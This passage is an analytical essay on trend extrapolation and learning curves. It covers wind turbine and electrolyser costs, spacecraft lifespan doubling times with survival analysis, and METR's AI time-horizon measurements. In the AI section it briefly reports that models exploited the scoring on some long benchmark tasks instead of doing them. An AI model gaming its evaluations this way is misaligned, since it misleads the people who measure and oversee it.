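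The choice may not matter much for a forecast of the world average. It matters for a country that keeps Chinese turbines out, because the Western price is the right starting point there and Western manufacturers may no longer benefit from Chinese experience. If turbine costs fall by 4% a year while cumulative installations grow by 20% a year, the Wright's law exponent is about 0.22. With that exponent, three doublings of worldwide installations would make Western turbines 37% cheaper if their manufacturers learn from all installations. If they learn only from their own, and those double once over the same period, Western turbines would become only 14% cheaper.

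Wind markets are already more separate than solar markets. Gerarden and colleagues note that manufacturers build turbines near where they will stand because transport is expensive. Dardour and colleagues add that European lenders and insurers remain wary of Chinese turbines. A wind farm in Europe cost $1,725 a kilowatt in 2025. Replacing a turbine that costs $1,104 a kilowatt with one that costs $400 would cut that to about $1,020, if nothing else changed. But these barriers may not last, since foreign orders for Chinese turbines grew by 64% in 2025.

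### Learning rates from below zero to 33%

Published learning rates for wind vary so much that a forecaster could support almost any view by choosing one. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) summarises earlier estimates, which the table shows alongside newer ones. The two turbine figures were converted from published rates and exponents.

| What the rate measures | Region | Learning rate | Source |
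|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine cost | Not specified | 5% | Lafond and colleagues |
| Turbine cost | World | about 14% | Baumgärtner and Farmer |
| Investment cost | European countries | 4% to 10% | *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* |
| Investment cost | China | 13% | Dardour and colleagues |
| | India | 21% | |
| | World | 25% | |
| | United States | 31% | |
| | Europe | 33% | |
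| Cost of electricity | European countries | −3% to 25% | *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* |
| Cost of electricity | World | 9.8% | |

The two estimates of the learning rate for turbines differ mainly because cumulative production grew at different rates. Cost falls by about 4% a year in both, but cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.357 in the record that Lafond and colleagues used, about twice as fast as in the calculation for Baumgärtner and Farmer. That difference alone would lower the learning rate from 14% to between 7% and 8%. The rest of the drop, to 5%, occurs because the regression by Lafond and colleagues gives most weight to the years when production grew fastest, and cost fell less per doubling in those years. The comparison slightly favours Moore's law for turbines, since the annual rate of cost decline was more stable than the learning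 rate.

Learning rates for the cost of electricity are usually higher than those for investment cost because they include gains in output per kilowatt. In figures from Dardour and colleagues, total capacity grew 6.7-fold (2.7 doublings) between 2010 and 2025, while investment cost fell by 59% and the cost of electricity by 71%. The endpoints give a learning rate of 28% for investment cost and 36% for electricity.

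The regional estimates are also misleading because a region's learning rate depends on how fast its installations grew as well as on how fast its costs fell. China has the lowest of the learning rates that Dardour and colleagues estimated, even though its investment cost fell by 6.9% a year from 2015 to 2025, compared with 3.4% in Europe and 2.8% in the United States. The bias that Nordhaus described makes learning look faster where installations grew more slowly.

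The world average fell by 6.9% a year over that decade, as fast as China's, even though costs fell much more slowly in several other large markets. It fell that fast because a growing share of new wind farms were in China, where they cost less. This shift can make the average fall faster than costs in most countries, but only until nearly all new wind farms are in the cheapest country.

The estimated learning rate also depends on the period covered. Turbine prices rose for much of the 2000s, as materials became more expensive and manufacturers struggled to meet demand, then started falling again around 2009. A record that begins in 2010 therefore starts near a peak. If investment cost that year was 20% above its long-run trend, the underlying learning rate would be 23% instead of 28%. A record that ended in 2008 would instead understate the learning rate, perhaps putting it near zero.

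### One curve or several?

Forecasting each component separately can capture the slowdown that a single curve misses, but it requires more estimates from the same short history. Baumgärtner and Farmer explored this trade-off with simulated costs. In one version, the cost of each of two components fell at a rate of 0.1 a year. In the second version, only one component's cost fell at that rate, while the other's fluctuated around a constant level. They fitted one curve to the total cost and separate curves to the components over the early years, forecast fifteen years ahead, and repeated this 5,000 times.

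When both simulated components improved equally fast, a single curve for total cost was slightly better with fewer than about 25 years of data, with no difference after that. When only one improved, separate curves for the components were better even with very little data. But the two rates differed by 0.1 in that simulation, and they differ by only about 0.04 for wind. With equal cost shares, the decline in total cost slows about six times as quickly in the simulation as it would for wind, so the simulation exaggerates the advantage of separate curves.

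Their comparison on real electricity costs found no statistically significant difference, and the opening example suggests why. A forecaster who fits the first twenty years and extends that average rate for another 25 will predict a cost that is too low by a factor of 1.2 because of the flat component. Yearly shocks of 5% would typically cause a larger error over the same period, a factor of 1.5. At fifty years the two errors are about equal, at factors of 1.8 and 1.9. Past data on wind cover too short a period to show the benefit at the horizons where it matters most.

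Separate curves also create problems. The balance-of-system cost is calculated by subtracting the turbine price from the total, so if the turbine price is $100 too high, the balance-of-system cost is $100 too low, even though the total is correct. Baumgärtner and Farmer also had to decide how long shocks to the world's average balance-of-system cost last. They had only one short series, so they borrowed a value from fossil fuel prices, which implies that half of a shock remains after about five years. (Their main text gives a different value, which implies that half remains after one year.) The choice has little effect on the floor but changes the uncertainty around it.

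For wind forecasts beyond about 2040, separate curves still seem the better choice, because the rates differ greatly and there is a plausible physical reason for the difference. If turbines make up half of the investment cost and fall by 4% a year while the rest stays flat, the total falls by 16% in ten years. This is close to the 19% fall by 2035 that Dardour and colleagues forecast, using learning curves that they adjusted for labour costs, permits and grid connections. Extending the 2010–2025 trend would give a fall of 45%.

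Dividing the cost further is harder to justify, because each additional curve needs its own price history and manufacturers publish few prices for individual parts. Still, towers and blades make up about half the cost of a turbine, and they may improve more slowly than the rest, which would slow the 4% decline.

### Which components share experience?

A new technology may not have a long record for any of its components, so the forecaster has to assume how learning works. *The structure of technological learning* shows how much these assumptions matter for electrolysers. It divides a plant into the stack (which splits the water), the supporting equipment, and engineering and construction.

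The two main types of stack are alkaline, which uses a liquid electrolyte and fairly cheap metals such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM), which uses platinum and iridium. The world has about 24 gigawatts of stacks, nearly all alkaline and only about 1 gigawatt PEM. If PEM costs fall with experience of both types, the first doubling takes another 24 gigawatts, but if they fall only with experience of PEM, it takes 1 gigawatt. At a 20% learning rate, cutting the cost of Western PEM stacks from $600 to $300 a kilowatt would require spending about $60 billion on stacks in the first case and $3 billion in the second. Reaching $100 would require $890 billion in the first case and $41 billion in the second.

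PEM improves faster in this calculation because its starting experience is smaller while its learning rate stays the same. If PEM manufacturers have already learned from alkaline stacks, they will learn less from their next gigawatt than the lower figure implies. Splitting experience between Chinese and Western manufacturers has a clearer drawback, because each group must then complete its own doublings to reach the same price.

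For the rest of the plant, the main uncertainty is whether learning is local or global. Construction depends on local workers, permits and rules, so experience may stay within a region. Supporting equipment could follow a worldwide curve if suppliers sell standard packages. With a learning rate of 10%, these two components would cost about $215 a kilowatt more in the United States in 2030 if all learning were local than if it were global. In China the difference is negligible because the costs are already low. Together, the assumptions about stacks and the rest of the plant can change the cost of American hydrogen by about $0.75 a kilogram, compared with a total cost of about $1 a kilogram for hydrogen from natural gas.

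The study compares these assumptions without testing which is true. Evidence from wind and solar gives some support to global learning, since national balance-of-system costs move back towards the world average in both. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that about 30% of the gap closes each year for wind, twice the share for solar. But the average for wind has not fallen, so countries can share experience without their costs going down. Likewise, the cost of an electrolyser plant's components outside the stack could stay flat instead of falling at the assumed 10% learning rate. Those components make up most of the plant's cost, so even free stacks would then cut the total by less than half.

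## Spacecraft lifespans: how the choice of group changes the doubling time

Spacecraft vary much more than the parts of a wind farm do. Some orbit a distant planet for over a decade, while others deliberately crash into the Moon after a few days. Their average lifespan therefore depends on which spacecraft the analyst includes and how the analyst assigns them to dates.

In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021, first published in 2019), Berleant, Kodali and colleagues looked for exponential progress in space exploration. They measured progress by lifespan, the time from a spacecraft's launch until it stopped working. They included craft that had explored at least one body other than the Earth and the Sun, and plotted each lifespan against the date it ended.

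### Doubling times from 2.6 to 17 years

The least-squares trend line for all these craft was

lifespan in years = 2^(−4.664 + 0.138·(end year − 1959))

The doubling time is 1/0.138, or 7.2 years. But the chart shows lifespans rising steeply until the 1990s and hardly at all afterwards, a change that a single line can't show. For NASA-led missions that ended in or after 1992, the doubling time was 17 years.

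*Trends in technology development in the US and USSR*, a later article in The Space Review by members of the same group, fits separate lines to American and Soviet spacecraft. It covers 1959 to 1989, from Luna 1 to Phobos 2, the last Soviet deep-space mission.

| Group | End dates | Yearly increase in lifespan | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American deep-space craft | 1959–1989 | 31% | 2.6 years |
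| Soviet deep-space craft | 1959–1989 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| All deep-space craft | 1959–2018 | 10% | 7.2 years |
| Earth satellites | from 1967 | 6% | 12.2 years |
| NASA-led deep-space craft | 1992–2018 | 4% | 17.4 years |

According to the fitted lines, a Soviet craft in 1959 lasted about five days and an American one about three, but American craft overtook Soviet ones in 1965. Neither growth rate could continue for long, since the American line, extended to 2018, gives a lifespan of more than 60,000 years.

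The slower rates also give very different forecasts. Over two decades, a 5-year lifespan would grow to 34 years at the rate for all deep-space craft, but only to 11 years at NASA's later rate.

These rates are estimated from very few craft. The dataset contained 113 craft from all countries when *How Predictable is Space Exploration?* (Howell, 2020) used it, so a line for one country or period has far fewer. Suppose the later NASA line was fitted to 25 craft spread evenly over 26 years, with lifespans that typically differ from the line by a factor of 2.8. Its slope of 0.058 would then have a standard error of 0.04, so lifespans could plausibly be doubling every seven years or not growing at all.

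Berleant and colleagues also fitted Wright's law, using the number of craft in place of cumulative production. They counted Luna 1 as the eighth craft because its builders could learn from seven earlier failures. The exponent was 2.528, so each doubling of the count multiplied lifespan by 2^2.528, or about 6. The typical error was 2.459, compared with 2.485 for Moore's law. The two laws were also nearly tied across dozens of other technologies. Berleant and colleagues do not give units for the errors, but if they are in powers of two, like the scale of the main chart, both laws typically miss by a factor of more than five.

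The bias that Nordhaus described probably inflates this exponent, because the count grew slowly, from 8 to about 120 in six decades, or 4.6% a year. Outside progress at the fitted rate would have produced an exponent of about 2 by itself. The slight advantage of Wright's law may also have little to do with learning, because both the count and lifespans multiplied quickly in the 1960s and slowly afterwards.

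### Satellites that fail but stay in orbit

For Earth satellites, Berleant and colleagues fitted

average lifespan in years = 0.549·2^((end year − 1957)/12.17)

This equation implies a doubling time of about 12 years, but their text gives 15. *Moore's Law and Space Exploration* (Howell, Kodali and colleagues, 2019) repeats the 15-year figure. Over thirty years, lifespan would grow by a factor of 5.5 under the equation and by a factor of 4 with a 15-year doubling time. Under Wright's law, lifespan roughly doubled each time the cumulative number of satellites in the analysis doubled.

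The data are a poor guide to how long satellites work. The catalogue does not record when a satellite stops operating, so Berleant and colleagues used the date of its last change of status. For about 90% of the satellites in the analysis, this was the date of re-entry. A satellite that failed on its first day and fell ten years later would count as lasting ten years. They also had to leave out the 43% of satellites still in orbit, working or dead, which they acknowledge could cause a huge bias. The fitted rate may reflect a shift towards higher orbits, where thinner air slows satellites less, as much as any improvement in engineering.

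### How new operators hold down the average

Berleant and colleagues suggest that the trend may have flattened after 1990 because progress stalled, or because new operators' short-lived first craft pulled down the average. In 2014 the Luxembourg company LuxSpace completed the first commercial mission beyond Earth orbit, the Manfred Memorial Moon Mission. It lasted about 11 days, while the trend line predicted about eight years. The mission was an advance for commercial spaceflight, but including it lowers the fitted rate of progress.

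The next table shows how the average lifespan can stall while every operator improves. Lifespans are in years, and each active operator launches the same number of craft in each period.

| Period | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| Second | 9 | 1 | – | 5 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

By the third period, operator A's craft last 2.4 times as long and operator B's last twice as long, but the pooled average does not change. A line fitted to the logarithms of the lifespans would show a decline, because very short lifespans affect it more than they affect the ordinary average. The geometric mean, which is the average on a logarithmic scale, falls from 5 years to 3 and then to 2.9. A customer of operator A who relied on the pooled rate would expect no improvement.

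The NASA data exclude the new operators and still show slow growth in lifespans. Berleant and colleagues conclude that both explanations may play a part. Their comparison does not show how much each contributes, because the 7-year doubling time covers all operators since 1959 and the 17-year one covers NASA since 1992. To isolate the effect of new operators, they would also need a trend line for all operators since 1992.

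The mix of missions also affects the doubling time. *Trend Extrapolation for Technology Forecasting* (Tsai and Berleant, 2025) found that most lunar craft lasted less than five years, whereas some craft sent to Jupiter or Saturn lasted more than twenty. The mix may now be shifting towards the Moon. *Space Science in 2026* (Luinstra and Warren, 2026) reports that 2025 brought the first fully successful commercial lunar mission and that the 2026 schedule includes more lunar launches. A large number of landers designed to work for two weeks would make spacecraft technology appear to be getting worse, even if they all lasted as long as planned.

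### Launch dates hide progress and end dates create it

Launch date shows roughly when engineers built a craft, but grouping craft by launch date makes recent ones appear short-lived. A craft has no final lifespan until it stops working, so among craft launched three years ago, only those that failed within three years have one. This problem can last for decades, as it has for the two Voyager probes, launched in 1977. Supercluster, a space news site, reports that engineers have found a way to keep Voyager 2's three remaining instruments running for at least another year.

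Berleant and colleagues sorted by end date to avoid this bias, but doing so creates the opposite bias. No deep-space craft that stopped working in 1965 could have lasted ten years, because the first had flown only six years earlier. Long lifespans can appear only later in the record, even if engineers could build long-lasting craft from the start.

Suppose operators launch three craft every year from 1959 to 2018 and the technology never improves. Of each year's three craft, one lasts 1 year, one lasts 5 and one lasts 20, so the true average is always 8.7 years. At the end of 2018, an analyst averages the completed lifespans.

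| Sorted by launch date | Average | Sorted by end date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1998 | 8.7 years | 1960–1963 | 1 year |
| 1999–2013 | 3 years | 1964–1978 | 3 years |
| 2014–2017 | 1 year | 1979–2018 | 8.7 years |

Spacecraft lifespans seem to fall sharply when sorted by launch date and rise sharply when sorted by end date. An exponential fitted to the individual craft that ended by 1989 has a doubling time of 14 years, even though those craft did not improve. American and Soviet lifespans doubled much faster than that, so much of the early progress was probably real.

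In this example the false trend stops after twenty years, when the longest-lived craft begin to fail. For satellites it can continue much longer, because some orbits last for centuries. If satellites had been launched at a constant rate since 1957, with orbital lifetimes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from five weeks to 1,000 years, their average age at re-entry would have risen from 2.1 years in 1967 to 9.4 years in 2017. Unchanging technology would then appear to improve with a doubling time of about 24 years, half the rate Berleant and colleagues found.

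Growth in the number of launches also lowers the average lifespan of craft grouped by end date. If launches in the three-craft example grow by 5% a year, the average eventually settles at 5.9 years instead of 8.7, because a larger share of the craft failing in any year are short-lived ones from recent, larger batches. An expanding space programme can therefore look less reliable than a shrinking one with identical craft.

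Plotting spacecraft by end date also assigns progress to the wrong period. When the Voyagers stop working, they will add two lifespans of about fifty years to the latest end of the chart, although their technology dates from the 1970s.

Exponential growth in lifespan by end date cannot continue, however good spacecraft become, because it leads to a paradox that Howell describes. If the average satellite lifespan by end date keeps doubling every 12.17 years, it starts to grow by more than one year per year in late 2017. From then on, satellites that fail later must, on average, have been launched earlier. By 2046 the average lifespan would be about 89 years, longer than the time since Sputnik. For deep-space craft, growth passes one year per year in about 2017, and the average lifespan exceeds the time since Sputnik in about 2038.

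### Counting the craft that still work

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use launch dates without discarding working craft. If a craft has worked for ten years so far, its lifespan is unknown but is at least ten years. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses this information to calculate the share of craft that survive beyond a given age:

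share surviving = product of (1 − d/n) over each age at which craft failed

Here n is the number of spacecraft known to have been working just before that age, and d is the number that failed at that age.

Suppose three craft failed after 1, 3 and 6 years, and two others are still working after 4 and 8 years. The share surviving beyond 1 year is 4/5. Four craft were still working until the next failure, at 3 years, so the share surviving beyond 3 years is 4/5 × 3/4 = 60%. An analyst who counted only the three failed craft would get 33%. The method assumes that craft still under observation have the same prospects as others of the same age.

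A forecaster can estimate a doubling time by assuming that typical lifespan grows exponentially with launch date and choosing the growth rate that makes the whole record most likely. For the likelihood, each failed craft contributes the probability of failing when it did, and each working craft contributes the probability of lasting at least as long as it has.

In *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles*, Grile, Wagenblast and Bettinger (2025) applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to deep-space craft from 1958 to 2022, both as a single group and by decade. They found that the craft as a group were especially prone to early failure, that reliability had increased over time, and that American missions were the most reliable. The increase in reliability is better evidence of real progress than a rising trend in lifespans plotted by end date, but it does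 not establish that lifespans grew exponentially.

### Adding NASA's budget

Some of the same researchers tried to improve the forecasts by adding more information. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2021), in *Spacecraft for Deep Space Exploration*, fitted

log₂ L = α + β₁·t + β₂·log₂ S + error

where L is the longest lifespan among craft launched in year t, and S is a moving average of NASA's budget after inflation. They used launches from 1959 to 1999, since every craft from those years except the Voyagers had stopped working. This largely avoids the launch-date bias but sacrifices two decades of data.

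Without the Voyagers, β₁ was 0.089 and β₂ was 0.94. At a constant budget, the longest lifespan would double every 11 years, and a 10% larger budget would go with a lifespan about 9% longer. Including the Voyagers, with an assumed lifespan of 48 years, changed the estimates only slightly.

Tsai and colleagues conclude that more funding would speed up progress, but the regression does not establish this. A larger budget can pay for more launches, which raises the expected maximum lifespan even if individual craft are no better. For example, if each craft is equally likely to last 1, 5 or 20 years, a single craft lasts 8.7 years on average, while the longest-lived of three lasts 15.4 years on average.

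The budget model fitted the data better than an exponential in time alone, as a model with an extra variable almost always does. Tsai and colleagues tried 20 lengths for the moving average and kept the one with the smallest error, so the statistical significance of the budget effect is probably overstated. They extended both models to 2020, but the only completed lifespans available for comparison came disproportionately from short-lived craft, which left them without a clean test on data outside the fitted period.

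### Time series and neural networks

Howell tested his forecasts on withheld data. He ordered the 113 craft by launch date and combined a rising trend with time-series models, in which a craft's deviation from the trend can depend on the deviations of earlier craft. He fitted the models to the first 85% of the craft and forecast the lifespans of the last 17.

The best models included a pattern that repeated every five launches, and were typically off by a factor of about 3.1, compared with 3.2 without it. Howell regards the pattern as real and suggests that NASA may wait for favourable planetary positions before launching long missions. But five launches do not correspond to a fixed number of years, and the improvement is small for a test on 17 craft.

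A flat forecast of 3.7 years for every withheld craft would have been slightly more accurate than any of Howell's models. Nobody could have known that number in advance, but the comparison shows that the models did not predict which craft would last longer. The actual lifespans of the withheld craft did not rise with launch order, perhaps because the data omitted recent craft that were still working. Howell expected time-series methods to avoid this bias, but they cannot recover lifespans missing from the data.

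One of his two preferred models, refitted to all 113 craft, forecast a lifespan of 5.8 years for the next craft, with an 80% interval from about seven months to 56 years. The interval reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to help much in planning a mission.

Tsai and Berleant used neural networks that process sequences, with data on 177 craft launched up to 2022, of which 37 were still working. They started from an equation in which lifespan grows exponentially with launch date. Since the launch date equals the end date t minus the lifespan ℓ,

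ℓ = ℓ₁₉₅₉·2^((t − ℓ − 1959)/D)

where ℓ₁₉₅₉ is the fitted lifespan for a launch in 1959 and D is the doubling time. This removes Howell's paradox, because ℓ always grows by less than one year per year. It does not remove the selection problem, since Tsai and Berleant still fit it only to craft that have stopped working. In the three-craft example, the fit would again find progress where there was none.

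Two networks replaced the fitted equation. The first was trained to predict lifespans from end dates, and the second to reproduce the first's predictions from launch dates. As described, the first network's input included the lifespan it was supposed to predict, which may explain why its typical error was only a factor of 1.14.

They then compared the second network's predictions with actual lifespans. With only dates as inputs, the network was typically off by a factor of 6.1. Adding launch mass, destination, type of mission, country and government funding reduced the error to a factor of 4.2. This version also beat a regression with extra variables.

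Tsai and Berleant were right to hold back the latest craft for testing, but they chose the networks' settings by minimising the error on those same craft, so the reported errors are probably too low. The test also favours pessimistic forecasts, because recent craft have a known lifespan only if they have already failed. A fairer test would fix the settings in advance and count a working craft as evidence against any forecast lifespan it has outlived.

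## AI capabilities: doubling times that differ by task and period

The doubling time in forecasts of artificial intelligence depends on which cases and years the analyst includes, a weakness these forecasts share with those of spacecraft lifespans. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than the expert.

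METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizons of the most capable models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are closer to four months. Over three years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 35 hours at the first rate, or most of a working week, and to 512 hours at the second, or about three months of work.

### From task results to a doubling time

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task six times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

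p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β·(log h − log t)])

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a human takes to complete it, and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h·exp(−1.386/β), or h/4 if β = 1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 80% horizons of 3 to 4 hours where the 50% horizon is probably 16 hours or more.

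METR then fits a least-squares line to log h against release date for models that set a new record. The slope of this line gives the doubling time. The fit treats each horizon as exact, even though it is an estimate from an earlier fit with its own errors.

### Seven months, four months or three

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026, after enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows the doubling times in days.

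| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks | Three-year growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 | 196 | 48-fold |
| 2023–2025 | 165 | 131 | 330-fold |
| 2024–2025 | 109 | 89 | 5,300-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old estimates with the new ones. METR rounds the 196-day doubling time to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. This rounding reduces the implied growth over three years from 48-fold to 35-fold.

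Progress seems to have sped up, but the estimated rate since 2024 is based on very few models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A few months later, METR's fit to the old tasks gave 109 days for the whole period since the start of 2024, shorter than either earlier figure. A handful of releases in late 2025 and a different way of dividing the record were enough to change the estimate.

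The choice of tasks also affects measured progress. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 54 times that of the first GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, when measured with the old tasks, and 91 times when measured with the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

As of October 2026, Metavert gives METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Over three years, that interval corresponds to growth of 120-fold to 1,500-fold.

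The newest models' horizons are the hardest to estimate, because these models complete nearly all of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR first reported 14.5 hours, then found a modelling mistake. Correcting it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less, which lowered the estimated growth rate (METR, 2026). Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

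In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, with weaker performance on work that requires judgment.

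### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the accuracy of the human task times used to calculate it. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

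On a logarithmic scale, if every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up and its slope stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it changes the slope. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, so that a typical expert's time is proportional to the measured time raised to the power 1.2. Each measured doubling is then an increase by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, and a doubling time of 131 days shortens to 109. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

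The time a task takes a person may also be an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) let difficulty vary flexibly with human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

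That could account for some but not all of the apparent acceleration, because the best models crossed the easy region between 2023 and early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already past that region in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. The horizon therefore doubled about every three and a half months, and even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 would give a doubling every five months.

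Cheating inflates the longest horizons. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting those runs as failures would lower a measured success rate of 50% to 42% or less.

### Different tasks, different levels and rates

METR (2026) found that models had similar time horizons for mathematics and software. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

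METR found exponential growth in other domains too, at broadly similar rates. If the rates are similar, the 40- to 100-fold gap for visual computer use is a delay of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is about two years at one doubling every four months or three to four years at one every seven. But if software horizons doubled every four months and visual ones every seven, a 40-fold gap would become a 580-fold gap in three years. A pooled rate halfway between the two would predict 134-fold growth for both, which is too low for software and too high for visual computer use, each by a factor of nearly four. As with national solar costs, a gap in level does not show whether the rates differ.

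Prices for AI have fallen at even more varied speeds. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold a year on some tests and 900-fold on others. After a year, work that had cost $900 would cost $100 at the first rate and $1 at the second. Even the slower rate is far faster than any on record for computer chips. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so they had been observed for the shortest time.

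Unlike most jobs, all of METR's main tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. The November update included two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check success.

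*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary research work is already enormous. Naam used data on work inside Google and OpenAI, with the OpenAI figures published in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. The corresponding figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios of benchmark horizon to real-work horizon were smaller, at 33 and 41.

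Part of that gap comes from the benchmark figure of 26.7 hours, which was converted from a general index of AI capabilities and lies far above the range that METR's tasks could measure. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone. A low horizon on real work would not by itself contradict the doubling time, since METR's line could be 40 times too high for such work and still have the right slope. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, software benchmarks will be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as to its current level.

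### Has growth passed its inflection?

METR's trend line has an R² of 0.98, but the early part of an S-curve would fit an exponential just as well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that growth had already begun to level off. They fitted a sigmoid, the logistic S-curve, to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025:

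h = γ / (1 + exp[−(δ₁·d + δ₂)])

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection, the date of fastest absolute growth, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid typically missed the horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted its three parameters by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential's two parameters by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of minutes. Suppose a curve predicts 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5 minutes, and 156 minutes for one whose horizon is 173. The second squared error is nearly 12 times the first when measured in minutes, but the first is 45 times the second when measured in logarithms. The sigmoid therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on the six years of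 growth before them.

METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that when a logistic curve is fitted using only data from its early part, tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Wagenvoort's simulations of S-curves support this. METR also found that its exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A hyperbola has the form h = a/(T − t), so its doubling time keeps shrinking and the horizon h becomes infinite at date T. The comparison predates most of the recent acceleration, which a hyperbola would fit better than a single exponential does.

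Later models have ruled out this particular sigmoid. In the data Ge and colleagues used, the best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, so a curve with its inflection there would level off at about three and a half hours. Before the paper appeared, METR had estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, though its interval included that ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The new tasks account for some of the difference, since they raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but the same percentage increase would raise the ceiling to only about five and a half hours.

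Ge and colleagues had a second model, which is harder to dismiss. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)

Base capability comes mostly from larger models and more data. Reasoning comes from training models to work through a problem in writing before answering, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning.

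As with Moore's three sources of progress in chips, the growth rates of the factors add up. If three technologies each grow at rate 1 before levelling off one after another, the total grows at rate 3, then 2, then 1, then stops. On this view, apparently exponential growth lasts only while new technologies take over from old ones. Growth from a fixed set of technologies can only slow down, but the growth METR measured sped up after 2023. The model explains this by adding reasoning partway through, so its forecast assumes that nothing comparable arrives afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction.

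The second model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found an advance roughly in line with the trend, but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on tests in September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. Together with the November update, these results are evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. The evidence covers only about one doubling time since the two forecasts diverged, so there could still be a more gradual slowdown that it doesn't yet show.

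### Forecasting from computing power and research

METR's line is the AI version of Moore's law, since only the date matters. The counterpart of Wright's law relates progress to what developers put in, chiefly computing power and research. A common summary is effective compute, which multiplies the computing power used in training, C, by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. If the horizon is a power law of effective compute, then

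h = K·(A·C)^k

and its growth rate is

μ = k·(growth rate of A + growth rate of C)

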